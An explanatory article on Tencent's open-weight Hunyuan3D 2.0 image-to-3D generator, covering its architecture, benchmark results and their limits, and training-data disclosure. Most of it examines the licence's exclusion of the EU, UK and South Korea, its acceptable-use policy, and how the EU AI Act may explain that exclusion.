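# Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0 and Its Licence Excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea

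## What Tencent released and what its own tests show

Hunyuan3D 2.0 is an AI system that turns a single picture of an object into a coloured 3D model. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat, published it on 21 January 2025. The system produces a mesh, which is the object's surface stored as connected triangles, and a texture map, which is a flat image that wraps around the mesh to give it colour. Tencent published both the code and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer without creating an account or asking Tencent. People call a model released this way open-weight, whatever its licence allows. Tencent's licence grants no rights in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent (2025) offered three models for download on Hugging Face, a website where developers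 share AI models: one for shape, one for texture and one that removes lighting from the input picture.

Game studios, film-makers and robotics researchers need large numbers of 3D objects, and making one by hand takes sketching, modelling and texturing, each with its own software and skills. Developers could already build on strong open-weight models for images and language, such as Stable Diffusion and Llama, but they had much less to start from in 3D. *Hunyuan3D 2.0* (2025), the system's technical report, gives this gap as the reason Tencent's Hunyuan3D Team published its work. Trellis, an open-source generator from December 2024, could already produce textured meshes, however, and Tencent used it as a point of comparison. The Decoder's *New Tencent AI model Hunyuan3D 2.0 turns 2D images into detailed 3D* noted that Nvidia, Stability AI and Meta were also working on 3D generation.

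### From picture to mesh

The system makes the shape first and then colours it, so users can stop at a bare mesh or have the system paint one they modelled by hand.

Meshes are hard for a generative model to work with because two objects rarely have the same number or arrangement of triangles. Tencent therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it, to convert shapes into a more regular format. This network, Hunyuan3D-ShapeVAE, starts from points on the object's surface, each with its position and the direction the surface faces there. With evenly spread points alone, the network usually failed to restore the details of complex objects, so the team added a second set concentrated at edges and corners. An algorithm picks a well-spaced subset from each set, and the encoder condenses all the points into one token (a short list of numbers) for each point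 picked. The released version uses at most 3,072 tokens per object. The team varied the number of tokens during training because using fewer reduces computation, while using more keeps more detail.

The decoder predicts a signed distance function, which gives the distance from any point in space to the nearest surface, with the sign showing whether the point is inside or outside the object. The surface is wherever the function equals zero. A standard algorithm called marching cubes then converts the function into a triangle mesh by going through a grid of small cubes and placing triangles where the sign changes. In training, the main penalty is the squared difference between predicted and true distances at sampled points. A second, weighted penalty keeps the space of token values compact and continuous, which makes the next model easier to train.

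The next model, Hunyuan3D-DiT, generates the tokens from a picture. The software first removes the background, centres the object on white and passes the result to DINOv2, an existing image encoder, at 518 × 518 pixels. The resulting features guide a transformer, which turns random noise step by step into tokens that describe a plausible shape.

Tencent trained the transformer by flow matching. Take a random noise sample x₀ and the tokens of a real training shape x₁, and draw a straight line between them. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the position on the line is

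xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

and the velocity along it is constant: x₁ − x₀. The model receives the position, the time and the image features, and has to predict the velocity. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over random choices of noise, shape and time.

Suppose one coordinate is −0.4 in the noise and 0.8 in the real shape. The target velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. At t = 0.25 the position is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. If the model predicts a velocity of 1.2 at that point, its error is zero; if it predicts 1.0, the squared error is 0.04. Moving from −0.1 at a velocity of 1.2 for the remaining 0.75 units of time covers 0.9 and ends at 0.8, the value in the real shape.

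During generation, the model has no known x₁ to aim for. It starts from fresh noise, predicts a velocity, takes a short step in that direction and predicts again. It needs many short steps because one picture can match many shapes (the picture doesn't show the back of the chair, for example), so early predictions average over the possible shapes and become more specific only as the sample moves. The ShapeVAE decoder then turns the finished tokens into a mesh.

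### From mesh to coloured object

The lighting in an input image has to be removed before Hunyuan3D-Paint, the texture model, can colour the object. A vase photographed with a lamp on its left has a bright left side and a shadow on its right. If the software copied that shading into the texture map, the shadow would stay in place when a game engine lit the vase from the other direction. Tencent's team trained a separate model to convert images with varied lighting into evenly lit ones, using pairs of renderings, one under random environmental lighting and one under even white light.

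The software then chooses which directions to paint from. It starts with four views at right angles to one another and adds others one at a time, each time picking the view that shows the most surface not yet covered, for a total of 8 to 12. For each view, it renders two maps from the mesh, one of surface direction and one of position, which the image generator uses to locate the geometry.

Tencent built the image generator by training Stable Diffusion 2 for a further 80,000 steps on renderings of 3D objects. The team added two attention modules that run in parallel. One connects every view to the input picture, and the other connects the views to each other so that details such as stripes line up between neighbouring views. A frozen copy of the original Stable Diffusion weights processes the input picture, which the team found kept results from drifting towards the look of computer renderings.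 Each training batch used 6 of 44 fixed viewpoints, which prepared the model to paint from any of the 44.

The last step is baking. A separate model sharpens each painted view, and the software projects all the views onto the flat texture map. Some patches stay blank because no view shows them, for instance inside a fold. The software fills these with an average of the colours at nearby points on the mesh, giving closer points more weight.

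### How strong the results are

Tencent's clearest result is for its autoencoder, ShapeVAE, because the margin is wide and each output can be compared with a correct original. The team compressed shapes, restored them and measured how closely the copies matched the originals by intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume they occupy together. ShapeVAE reached 93.6%, against 88.43% for Direct3D, the next best of three published methods. Near the surface, where fine detail sits, ShapeVAE scored 89.16% and Direct3D 81.55%. Direct3D had the advantage of using 3,072 tokens per shape, compared with ShapeVAE's 1,024. The test shows how well the system can store a shape it has been given, but a user with one photograph needs it to generate a new shape.

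Generation has no single right answer, so the team used two scoring models, ULIP and Uni3D, which place 3D shapes, pictures and text in a common numerical space and measure how close they are. Scores ending in "I" compare the generated mesh with the input picture, and those ending in "T" compare it with a caption that another AI model wrote for the picture. Higher scores mean a closer match.

| Model | ULIP-T | ULIP-I | Uni3D-T | Uni3D-I |
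|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelangelo (open) | 0.0752 | 0.1152 | 0.2133 | 0.2611 |
| Craftsman 1.5 (open) | 0.0745 | 0.1296 | 0.2375 | 0.2987 |
| Trellis (open) | 0.0769 | 0.1267 | 0.2496 | 0.3116 |
| Shape Model 1 (commercial) | **0.0799** | 0.1181 | 0.2469 | 0.3064 |
| Shape Model 2 (commercial) | 0.0741 | **0.1308** | 0.2464 | 0.3106 |
| Shape Model 3 (commercial) | 0.0746 | 0.1284 | 0.2516 | 0.3131 |
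| Hunyuan3D-DiT | 0.0771 | 0.1303 | **0.2519** | **0.3151** |

The team wrote that its model "produces the most condition following results", meaning the closest match to the input, but an unnamed commercial rival did better on both ULIP scores. Hunyuan3D-DiT's lead on Uni3D-T is 0.0003, about a tenth of one percent. *Hunyuan3D 2.0* gives neither the number of test pictures nor a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether that lead is due to chance. Tencent's model did come first or second on every score, which none of the other six models did.

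Later work by the same team casts doubt on these scores. *Hunyuan3D 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a successor with up to 10 billion parameters (the shape model in 2.0 has 1.1 billion), used the same four. The much larger model got exactly the same Uni3D-I score as 2.0, and the team conceded that the metrics "could not fully reflect the model capabilities". The team also claimed the best ULIP-T result for 2.5, at 0.0785, but the report's table leaves out Shape Model 1, which had scored 0.0799, while repeating the rows for the other two commercial rivals. In *Hunyuan3D 2.1* (2025), which Tencent published in the same month, version 2.1 beat those 2.5 results on three of the four scores, although the rows for Michelangelo, Craftsman and Trellis are identical in both reports. It seems likelier that the scores are too coarse to separate good systems than that Tencent's larger and more detailed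 model was mostly the worse one. If so, the narrow wins and losses of 2.0 mean little.

The test of complete, textured objects went better for Tencent. The team compared rendered images of the objects with those from Trellis and three commercial systems, and Hunyuan3D 2.0 came first on all four measures. One of them, CLIP-FID, uses an image-recognition model to measure how far apart two sets of images are, so lower is better. Hunyuan3D 2.0 scored 49.165, about 1% lower than the best commercial system (49.744) and 10% lower than Trellis (54.639). On a measure of how well the image matches the prompt, it scored 0.809 and the best rival 0.806. The team also listed LPIPS, which measures visual similarity to the input picture, among the metrics for this test, but the results table has a different measure instead.

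Hunyuan3D-Paint had a somewhat larger lead in a separate comparison of texturing alone, with text prompts, scoring a CLIP-FID of 26.44 against 28.83 for the runner-up, TexPainter. All five rivals in that test were published research methods, not commercial products.

The team also asked 50 volunteers to rate 300 results for visual quality, faithfulness to the input picture and overall satisfaction. A result that failed on either of the first two counted as a failure overall. The results were unselected, so the volunteers did not see only the system's best work. According to the team, Hunyuan3D 2.0 beat the systems it was compared with, especially on faithfulness. The written account leaves out who the volunteers were, how many of them rated each object and whether they knew which system had made it.

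Tencent did not name the commercial rivals in its tests. The technical report calls them "Model 1" to "Model 3", and the download page labelled them "Top Close-source Model" with a number, as it did even Trellis. Without product names and versions, nobody outside Tencent can repeat the comparison or check whether the rivals were current at the time. Hunyuan3D 2.0 outscored every open system that Tencent tried on every automatic measure reported, but it was only roughly level with the best commercial products of the day, so the tests do not support a claim of general superiority.

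### Training data and safety testing

The *Hunyuan3D 2.0* report describes the system's architecture in far more detail than its training data. Its account of the texture model's training mentions a "self-collected large-scale 3D dataset" but gives no size, origin or licence for the objects in it. The report does not describe a training set for the shape model. The closest it comes is in its survey of earlier research, which credits open 3D datasets, particularly Objaverse and Objaverse-XL, two large public collections. A 3D artist could not tell from the report whether the system was trained on their work. The texture model also inherits what Stable Diffusion learned from its own training images, which the report does not discuss.

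Five months later, Tencent disclosed more for version 2.1, listing over 100,000 objects for shape training. These came mainly from the public collections ShapeNet, ModelNet40, Thingi10K and Objaverse, together with "custom datasets" that it did not describe. For texture training, it used more than 70,000 objects that human annotators had helped select from Objaverse and Objaverse-XL. *Hunyuan3D 2.1* also describes how the team cleaned and sampled the data. Version 2.0 may well have used much of the same material, but Tencent has not said so, and the list for 2.1 is only weak evidence about 2.0.

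Neither report contains a safety evaluation. The team reported no test of whether the system would produce a likeness of a real person, a protected character or a working part for a weapon, and it described no filter on inputs or outputs. This omission matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because Tencent cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded or monitor what they make with them.

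### Later versions and their weights

Tencent has published weights for versions 2.0 and 2.1. In the first months after the January release, it also released smaller and faster variants of 2.0 and a variant that accepts several pictures of the same object.

Version 2.1, released in June 2025, changed the texture stage. Instead of a single colour image, the model produces three maps of the surface, which record its base colour without lighting, how metallic each part is, and how rough each part is. Graphics software can use these maps to work out how the object should look under any light, an approach known as physically based rendering. Tencent released the training code along with the weights, so other developers could retrain the system as well as run it. Tencent's download page has shown 35,456 downloads in a month, compared with 84,421 for 2.0.

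Also in June 2025, Tencent published a technical report on version 2.5, but its list of downloadable models from that summer does not include that version. The new shape model, LATTICE, produces finer detail and sharper edges. The team reported that in a user study against three commercial models, again unnamed, 2.5 won 72% of the time at turning pictures into 3D objects.

Tencent offered version 3.0 through its own website and a paid cloud service. Pandaily's *Tencent Unveils Hunyuan 3D 3.0 AI Model* and Notebookcheck both reported that Tencent planned to open-source a separate model, Hunyuan 3D Omni, but neither described an open-source release of 3.0. *Hunyuan 3D Models*, a help page from Scenario, which offers several of these versions to its customers, still treats 2.1 as the open-source baseline and recommends the newer 3.1 Pro for production work.

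The latest version is Hy3D 3.6, which Tencent released on 27 November 2026. Tencent (2026) announced it in English three days later as a tool for professional 3D work. It can produce meshes of up to 2 million faces and texture maps at 8K resolution, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯混元发布Hy3D 3.6，支持200万面与8K PBR贴图*. Hunyuan3D 2.0 finished the shape before it began on the colour, whereas Hy3D 3.6 compresses geometry and texture into one shared representation and generates both from it. Tencent then trained the new model further on the preferences of expert users. 中华网's *腾讯混元发布 Hy3D 3.6* (2026) reports that several hundred of Tencent's own 3D artists and modellers rated it well above comparable models in a blind test, but does not name the other models or give scores.

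Developers reach Hy3D 3.6 through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model on Tencent's servers. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026) lists that API, three Tencent platforms and a web service with five free generations a day, but mentions no downloadable weights. 中华网 doesn't mention any either. It reports more than 6.53 million community downloads of the Hunyuan3D series, presumably of the older, open-weight models.

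## What the licence permits and forbids

Tencent releases the weights of Hunyuan3D 2.0 under the Tencent Hunyuan 3D 2.0 Community License Agreement. A community licence is a company's own licence, which gives free use with restrictions that open-source licences do not allow. The agreement's entry in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, classifies it as "Source-available" and preserves an early version of the text. Tencent (2025) has since changed the licensor from THL A29 Limited, a company that no longer exists, to whichever companies in the Tencent group own the rights. It has also added clause 3(e), on how businesses present services built on the model.

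### What users may do

Section 2 lets users run, copy, distribute and modify the model free of charge, "for the Territory only". The Territory is the whole world except the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The licence does not ban commercial use, so a studio in Canada or Japan can sell what it makes without paying Tencent.

Under section 3, anyone who passes the model on, modified or not, may distribute it only within the Territory and must include a copy of the licence and mark any files they changed. Tencent encourages them to label their products "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan". The newer clause 3(e) requires a business that builds a service on the model to tell its users prominently who provides the service and that Tencent is not affiliated with it, so anyone who uses the label has to word it carefully.

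Larger companies need Tencent's permission, which it can refuse at its sole discretion. Section 4 applies this rule to any company whose products and services together had more than 1 million monthly active users "in the preceding calendar month" when the model was released. Tencent released it in January 2025, so only December 2024 counts. A start-up that had 50,000 users that month can grow to 20 million without asking, while a company that had 1.2 million must ask even if it has since lost most of them. Users of unrelated products count too, so a bank that had 2 million people on its app that month would need permission even to generate one 3D object. Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025) reproduces an earlier Tencent licence, from May 2024, that set the threshold at 100 million.

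Section 5(b) bans using the model or its "Output" (here, the meshes and texture maps it produces) to improve any other AI model. A robotics lab that generated 10,000 household objects to train a robot's vision system would break this rule. Oddly, imitating Hunyuan3D 2.0 seems to be allowed. If a developer trains a new model on the Output to perform similarly to Hunyuan3D 2.0, the licence treats the new model as a "Model Derivative", which 5(b) exempts. The developer would have to keep the imitation under Tencent's terms, but the robotics lab has no such option. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight language model, came with a very similar ban, which Meta dropped in Llama 3.1.

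Users also carry most of the legal risk. Under section 7, Tencent does not warrant that the Output is free of other people's rights, and under section 6(c), users must indemnify Tencent if a third party sues over their use of the model. A user who sues anyone for infringing the user's own rights through the model or its Output loses the licence on the day of filing. Tencent has not disclosed what it trained version 2.0 on, so a 3D artist who uses the system and suspects it was trained on their work would have to give it up to sue.

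### A chair made in Toronto and sold in Germany

Suppose a small game studio in Toronto photographs a chair, runs Hunyuan3D 2.0 on its own computer and puts the resulting mesh and texture map into a game. The licence permits this because Canada is in the Territory and the studio had few users in December 2024. The studio can sell the game in Canada, the United States or Japan. It probably has to tell players that the chair is machine-generated. Tencent's acceptable-use policy requires a conspicuous label on generated "information" in any public context, and the licence defines Output as information or content.

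The studio then puts the game on sale in Germany. The model never leaves Toronto, but section 5(c) also forbids users to "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" Output outside the Territory. Every copy sold in Germany distributes the chair outside the Territory, which puts the studio in breach. To comply, it would have to block sales in 29 countries or replace the chair in the versions it sells there.

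Under section 6(d), "Tencent claims no rights in Outputs You generate", and users are "solely responsible" for Outputs and what happens to them later. This seems to conflict with the ban in 5(c) on exporting the chair, unless 6(d) is about property and 5(c) is a promise. Tencent does not own the chair, so it has no claim against a German player who buys the game. The studio, however, agreed not to distribute Output in Germany in return for using the model, and people can make binding promises about things they own. Henderson and Lemley likewise argue that AI terms of use generally bind, at most, those who dealt with the AI company, and don't "run with" the output.

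The studio's lawyer could argue that in 6(d) Tencent gave up any control over Output. Stable Diffusion's licence has a similar disclaimer, but it begins "Except as set forth herein" and adds that no use of the output may contravene the licence. Tencent's clause has neither qualification, probably because of careless drafting. The wording of 6(d) is almost identical to that of a clause in Google's April 2024 terms for its Gemma models, and it was already in Tencent's licence of May 2024, which applied worldwide and had no ban on use abroad. Tencent apparently added 5(c) later and left the older clause unchanged. Since 5(c) expressly mentions Output, the reading that gives effect to both clauses seems stronger.

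Tencent could terminate the licence for this breach under section 8(b). The studio would then have to delete and stop using the "Works", which cover the model and anything derived from it. The licence lists Output separately, so the studio could apparently keep the chair. Section 5(c) is not on the list of clauses that survive termination, so the studio could argue that the ban on German sales ended with the licence, although Tencent might still claim damages for earlier sales. Clause 6(d) is not listed either, so the studio would lose Tencent's written assurance that it claims no rights in the chair. Under section 9, Hong Kong law governs any such dispute and only Hong Kong courts can hear it.

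### A user in Berlin

Tencent offers a developer in Berlin no licence at all. A line in capitals at the top of the agreement makes clear that it "does not apply" in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Tencent could therefore hardly sue the developer for breach of contract, and it would also have trouble relying on its own disclaimers of liability or on the clause about Hong Kong courts. (Someone from Toronto who accepted the licence at home and then ran the model on a laptop in Berlin would be in breach.)

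The exclusion confuses some users. In *Hunyuan License?*, a forum post about a Tencent video model with the same territorial terms, Arunderan asked whether people in the EU could put their videos on YouTube or use them commercially. The licence does not permit people in the EU to run the model at all, whether or not they publish the videos.

Without a contract, Tencent's claim would rest mainly on copyright in the code and the weights. Copyright is easier to claim in the code. EU law protects source code that is its author's own intellectual creation, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin. However, Henderson and Lemley note that the software for running a model is usually simple and easy to replace, so a user could load the weights with someone else's program. That may be harder for the texture model, since the instructions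 on the *Hunyuan3D 2.0* download page include installing two extra components from Tencent's code before running it.

### Whether copyright covers the weights

When Tencent released the model, a Hacker News commenter guessed that the exclusion was safe to ignore because "model weights aren't copyrightable, probably". Henderson and Lemley, a computer scientist and a law professor, come to much the same conclusion about American law. Copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of values in the weights. Henderson and Lemley compare this to prompting an image generator, which the US Copyright Office likens to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. They also argue that weights are functional, in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and US copyright doesn't protect procedures.

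One reply is that copyright already protects numbers that no human can read. A US appeals court held in 1983 that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

A better reply is that choosing the data, the algorithm and the settings is itself creative. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether those choices give developers authorship of the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a January 2024 blog post on EU law, also accepts that high-level control over training might be enough for authorship. The post finds the functional objection harder to answer, because each weight can be expressed only as its numerical value.

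Recent legal opinion in Europe leans against Tencent. Chambers calls copyright in weights "doubtful" and knows of no EU Court of Justice ruling that establishes it. Trade-secret law is unlikely to help either, because Tencent published the weights. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the EU's special right for databases might cover weights, but only makers based in the EU can hold that right, which seems to rule out Tencent. Tencent may have a better case in the UK. Chambers notes that the UK, unlike the EU, has a copyright regime for computer-generated works.

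A Chinese court has protected a model without relying on copyright. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had trained a model that turned users' photos into cartoon characters, and it accused the company behind a rival app, B612, of copying it. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models nearly identical in architecture and in some of their internal data. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) reports that the court ruled for Douyin under unfair competition law. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) confirms that it found no copyright infringement. The ruling could help Tencent against a competitor in China, but it does little against a hobbyist in Berlin, who is neither a competitor nor subject to Chinese law.

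The Hacker News reader may well be right about the weights, but a company in Berlin would still take a risk by building a product on that guess. Tencent's code is probably protected, and no European court has settled whether the weights are.

### The acceptable-use policy

Exhibit A of the licence is an acceptable-use policy that lists 20 forbidden uses. Tencent last modified the policy on 5 November 2024, eleven weeks before it released the model, and reserves the right to change it again.

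| Subject | Items | What users may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 | Use the model outside the Territory |
| Law | 2 | Break any applicable law |
| Harm | 3, 4, 6, 9, 10, 11, 16, 17, 18 | Harm themselves or others, exploit minors, harass, spread malware, expose personal data in order to harm, promote terrorism, discriminate, or exploit vulnerable groups |
| Deception | 7, 8, 12, 13 | Spread harmful falsehoods, fake online engagement, publish unlabelled AI content, or impersonate people |
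| Safeguards | 5 | Get around Tencent's safety measures |
| Automated decisions | 14 | Make high-stakes decisions in areas such as policing, medicine, credit and housing |
| Social ethics | 15 | Disrespect the morals of other countries or regions |
| Military | 19 | Use the model for military purposes |
| Professions | 20 | Practise law, medicine or another profession without a licence |

Much of this policy fits a 3D generator poorly, because a system that makes meshes doesn't decide who gets a mortgage or write fake reviews. Item 5 protects "safety guardrails and safeguards", although Tencent's technical report describes no filter on inputs or outputs. The fit is poor because Tencent reused the policy from its May 2024 licence for HunyuanDiT, an image generator. That policy had 19 items, and the only item Tencent added is the ban on use outside the Territory.

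Item 15 is the vaguest. It forbids any use that offends against the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries, without saying which countries or who decides. A caricature of a king might be harmless in Toronto but deeply offensive in Bangkok. In *License...?*, a discussion of another Tencent model with the same item, CyborgPaloma asked whether anyone was keeping a list of these standards, and worried that Tencent could use the vague wording against almost anybody. Another user thought this too extreme and read the terms as a way for Tencent to avoid responsibility for what users generate. That seems the more plausible explanation of Tencent's purpose, but CyborgPaloma is right that users cannot tell from the text when they have broken the rule.

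The policy also has gaps where a 3D generator most needs rules. No item mentions weapons or sexual images of adults, yet people can print a mesh as a working part or use one to make a sexual figure of a real person. The ban on military use would cover an army's drone part, and the items on illegality and harassment would cover many sexual images made without consent. But no specific rule covers a civilian who prints a gun part where that is legal, or someone who makes consensual adult content. OpenAI's usage policy, as Henderson and Lemley quote it, covered both weapons development and sexually explicit content.

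### Where the wording comes from

Tencent took much of its list of forbidden uses from earlier licences. The bans on impersonating people without consent and on practising a profession without a licence closely follow Llama 2's policy. Several others follow the OpenRAIL licences, which allow free use of a model except for listed purposes. Item 18, on exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to "materially distort the behavior" of its members, repeats the wording of the OpenRAIL licence for Stable Diffusion 2 almost exactly.

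Although the licence excludes the EU, its items 17 and 18 resemble Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour harmfully, as well as certain kinds of social scoring, which it describes in terms close to those of item 17. The wording probably reached Tencent through OpenRAIL, whose drafters could have taken it from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act. Item 18 is narrower than Article 5 because it applies only to someone who "intentionally" exploits a vulnerability, whereas Article 5 also covers systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour.

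*Hunyuan3D 2.0* explains that the texture model is a modified version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so Tencent could not freely choose all of the model's licence terms. Stable Diffusion's licence, CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include its use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own licence and to notify users of them.

Tencent's own policy would not satisfy the Stable Diffusion licence. That licence bans all medical advice, for example, while Tencent bans only unlicensed medical practice. It also forbids uses that have the effect of discriminating, while Tencent's item 17 covers only uses intended to discriminate or harm. Tencent deals with this by reprinting the Stable Diffusion licence in full in its legal notices and requiring users to comply with it. This is probably enough, although users have to read two overlapping lists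 to know what they may do with the texture model.

Stable Diffusion's licence is worldwide, so the developer in Berlin can use the original image model. It also lets developers add terms to their modified versions, which allows Tencent to keep its territorial limit on its changes.

### Later users and enforcement

Section 5(a) makes the policy part of the licence. It also requires anyone who passes the model on to include the restrictions in 5(a) and 5(b) in their own agreement and to notify the next user. They need not pass on 5(c), the ban on using Output abroad. Item 1 of the policy applies to later users, but it covers only the model and its derivatives. If the Toronto studio gave a modified model to a company in Vancouver, the studio would have to forbid the company to run the model in Germany, but 5(a) would not require the studio to forbid the sale of chairs there.

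This drafting is still stronger than most. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (January 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues found an acceptable-use policy for only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They argue that the legal force of such a policy is doubtful unless the developer builds it into binding terms and users either agree to it or have proper notice. Tencent has built its policy into the agreement, but the agreement treats mere use of the model as acceptance, and US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users had no real chance to notice. The problem grows as copies spread because, as Henderson and Lemley observe, people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing.

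To do more than terminate the licence, Tencent would have to sue for damages or an order to stop, or ask websites to remove copies. The licence sets no fines and gives Tencent no right to inspect what users do. Tencent would also have to discover the breach first, and Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor use. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms, even where the misuse was obvious. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the requests.

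On the model page for version 2.1, Tencent (2025) also included the setting "extra_gated_eu_disallowed: true", which appears to make Hugging Face block downloads by users in the EU. The setting's name suggests that it covers only the EU, and it cannot stop anyone from getting a copy elsewhere.

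## Whether AI regulation explains the exclusion

Tencent gives no reason for excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea. The licence leaves them out of its definition of the Territory, and the *Hunyuan3D 2.0* download page doesn't discuss the exclusion. When CyborgPaloma asked the company on Hugging Face to change the same terms on another model, nobody identifiable as Tencent answered. Tencent later removed the EU block from its language model *Hy3*. A user on that model's discussion page thanked it for "listening to the feedback", but Tencent gave no explanation there either. Its motives therefore have to be inferred, mainly from what the laws required and when.

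Outsiders have mostly guessed that EU law is the reason. In the January 2025 Hacker News thread about Hunyuan3D 2.0, a reader asked whether the clause was tied to EU rules on AI models and apparently got no reply. A longer argument followed in September 2025, in a Hacker News thread about HunyuanWorld-Voyager, a Tencent model with the same exclusion that turns a picture into a 3D scene. One commenter blamed the EU AI Act and complained that an online compliance checker had given an unclear answer even for a small open-source research project. Another called the exclusion "malicious compliance", arguing that Tencent would only need to summarise its training data, respect copyright and explain how it manages risk. Someone who works on compliance replied that the effort and the risk are considerable. Others pointed out that the UK and South Korea are not in the EU, and suggested South Korea's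 AI law and the UK's rules on chat services as separate causes. None of these commenters claimed to know Tencent's reasons.

### What the EU AI Act would have required

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, almost six months before Tencent released the model. Its most relevant rules are probably those for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes these models as a separate category with specific requirements. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

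The "malicious compliance" commenter was roughly right about the size of this job but overstated it, since the Act requires risk management only for the most powerful general-purpose models. The training-data summary could still have been awkward for Tencent, which has not disclosed what it trained version 2.0 on. So could the copyright policy, which under the Act's preamble applies wherever the training took place, including China. But reluctance to disclose can't be the whole explanation, because in June 2025 Tencent named the main datasets behind version 2.1 and still marked that model as closed to EU users.

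The dates are also evidence against a simple version of the theory. According to Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), the duties began on 2 August 2025, more than six months after the release, and models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If Tencent had offered Hunyuan3D 2.0 in the EU from the start, it would have had two and a half years to comply with Article 53.

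A cautious lawyer might still have advised against including the EU, because in January 2025 nobody knew in detail what the duties would involve. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025) dates the Commission's code of practice to 10 July 2025, its guidelines to 18 July and its template for the training-data summary to 24 July. Even after these documents appeared, Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the Act does not clearly say whether changing an older model after 2 August 2025 could make its provider lose the extra time to comply. Tencent issued several variants of 2.0 in the months after its release, so this uncertainty would have affected it directly. It also could not have withdrawn the weights from people in the EU if the rules turned out worse than expected.

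For breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Tencent's revenue in 2024 was about 660 billion yuan, so its maximum fine would be around 20 billion yuan. A fine near that size for a missing data summary seems very unlikely, but Tencent was giving the model away and had little direct income from EU users to offset the risk.

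The Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026. In November 2025 it had proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The proposal was mainly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, and it left the core of Article 53 in place. Later amendments are relevant to whether Tencent still needs the exclusion, but they can't have influenced a licence it published in January 2025.

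### Why the open-source exemption would not have helped

The Act relieves open-source developers of some of these duties. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that, to qualify under Article 53(2), the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Tencent meets the second condition, since it published the weights and described the architecture at length.

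The licence does not meet the first condition. Tencent requires large companies to ask permission, and the Commission's guidelines rule out licences that restrict use once a company passes a certain number of users. The ban on using Output to improve other AI models would be another obstacle. To qualify, Tencent would therefore have had to give up not only the territorial clause but also other terms that it presumably wanted for business reasons.

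Qualifying for the open-source exemption would also have relieved Tencent of only some duties. An open-source provider does not have to keep technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary, the two duties most likely to trouble Tencent. The Act exempts models built purely for scientific research as well, but Tencent's licence allows commercial use.

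### What Tencent gains by excluding the EU

One commenter in the September thread asked why Tencent didn't just include a disclaimer making users responsible for obeying their own law. Sections 5(a) and 7 of the licence already come close to that, but a disclaimer only governs the relationship between Tencent and its users. If the Act makes Tencent the provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, Tencent owes the Article 53 duties to the public and the regulator, and a contract with users can't remove them.

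Excluding the EU can shift a model provider's legal duties from the developer to another company. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which then builds it into an AI system and sells that system in the EU, the developer normally counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has "clearly excluded such use", the company that brought the system into the EU becomes the provider instead. Tencent's licence states its exclusion in capitals at the top, which is about as clear as a developer could make it. If the Toronto studio built Hunyuan3D 2.0 into a modelling app and sold the app in Germany, the studio would have to write the copyright policy and the training-data summary, assuming the model counts as general-purpose, even though it has no way of knowing what Tencent trained on.

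The ban on using Output outside the Territory also fits the Act. Article 2 extends the Act to companies outside the EU that provide or use an AI system whose output is used in the EU. This unusual rule may explain Tencent's unusual ban. If Tencent were only worried about where people ran the model, it would have had little reason to forbid the sale of a generated chair in Germany. The Act would also require providers of systems that generate images to mark the images as artificial in a machine-readable way. This is relevant to Hunyuan3D because texture maps are images, although meshes are not. Orrick notes that open-source AI systems are not exempt from the article that contains this requirement. The match between the ban and the Act is the best textual evidence that Tencent's lawyers had the Act in mind, although they could also have been thinking of a copyright claim over infringing Output.

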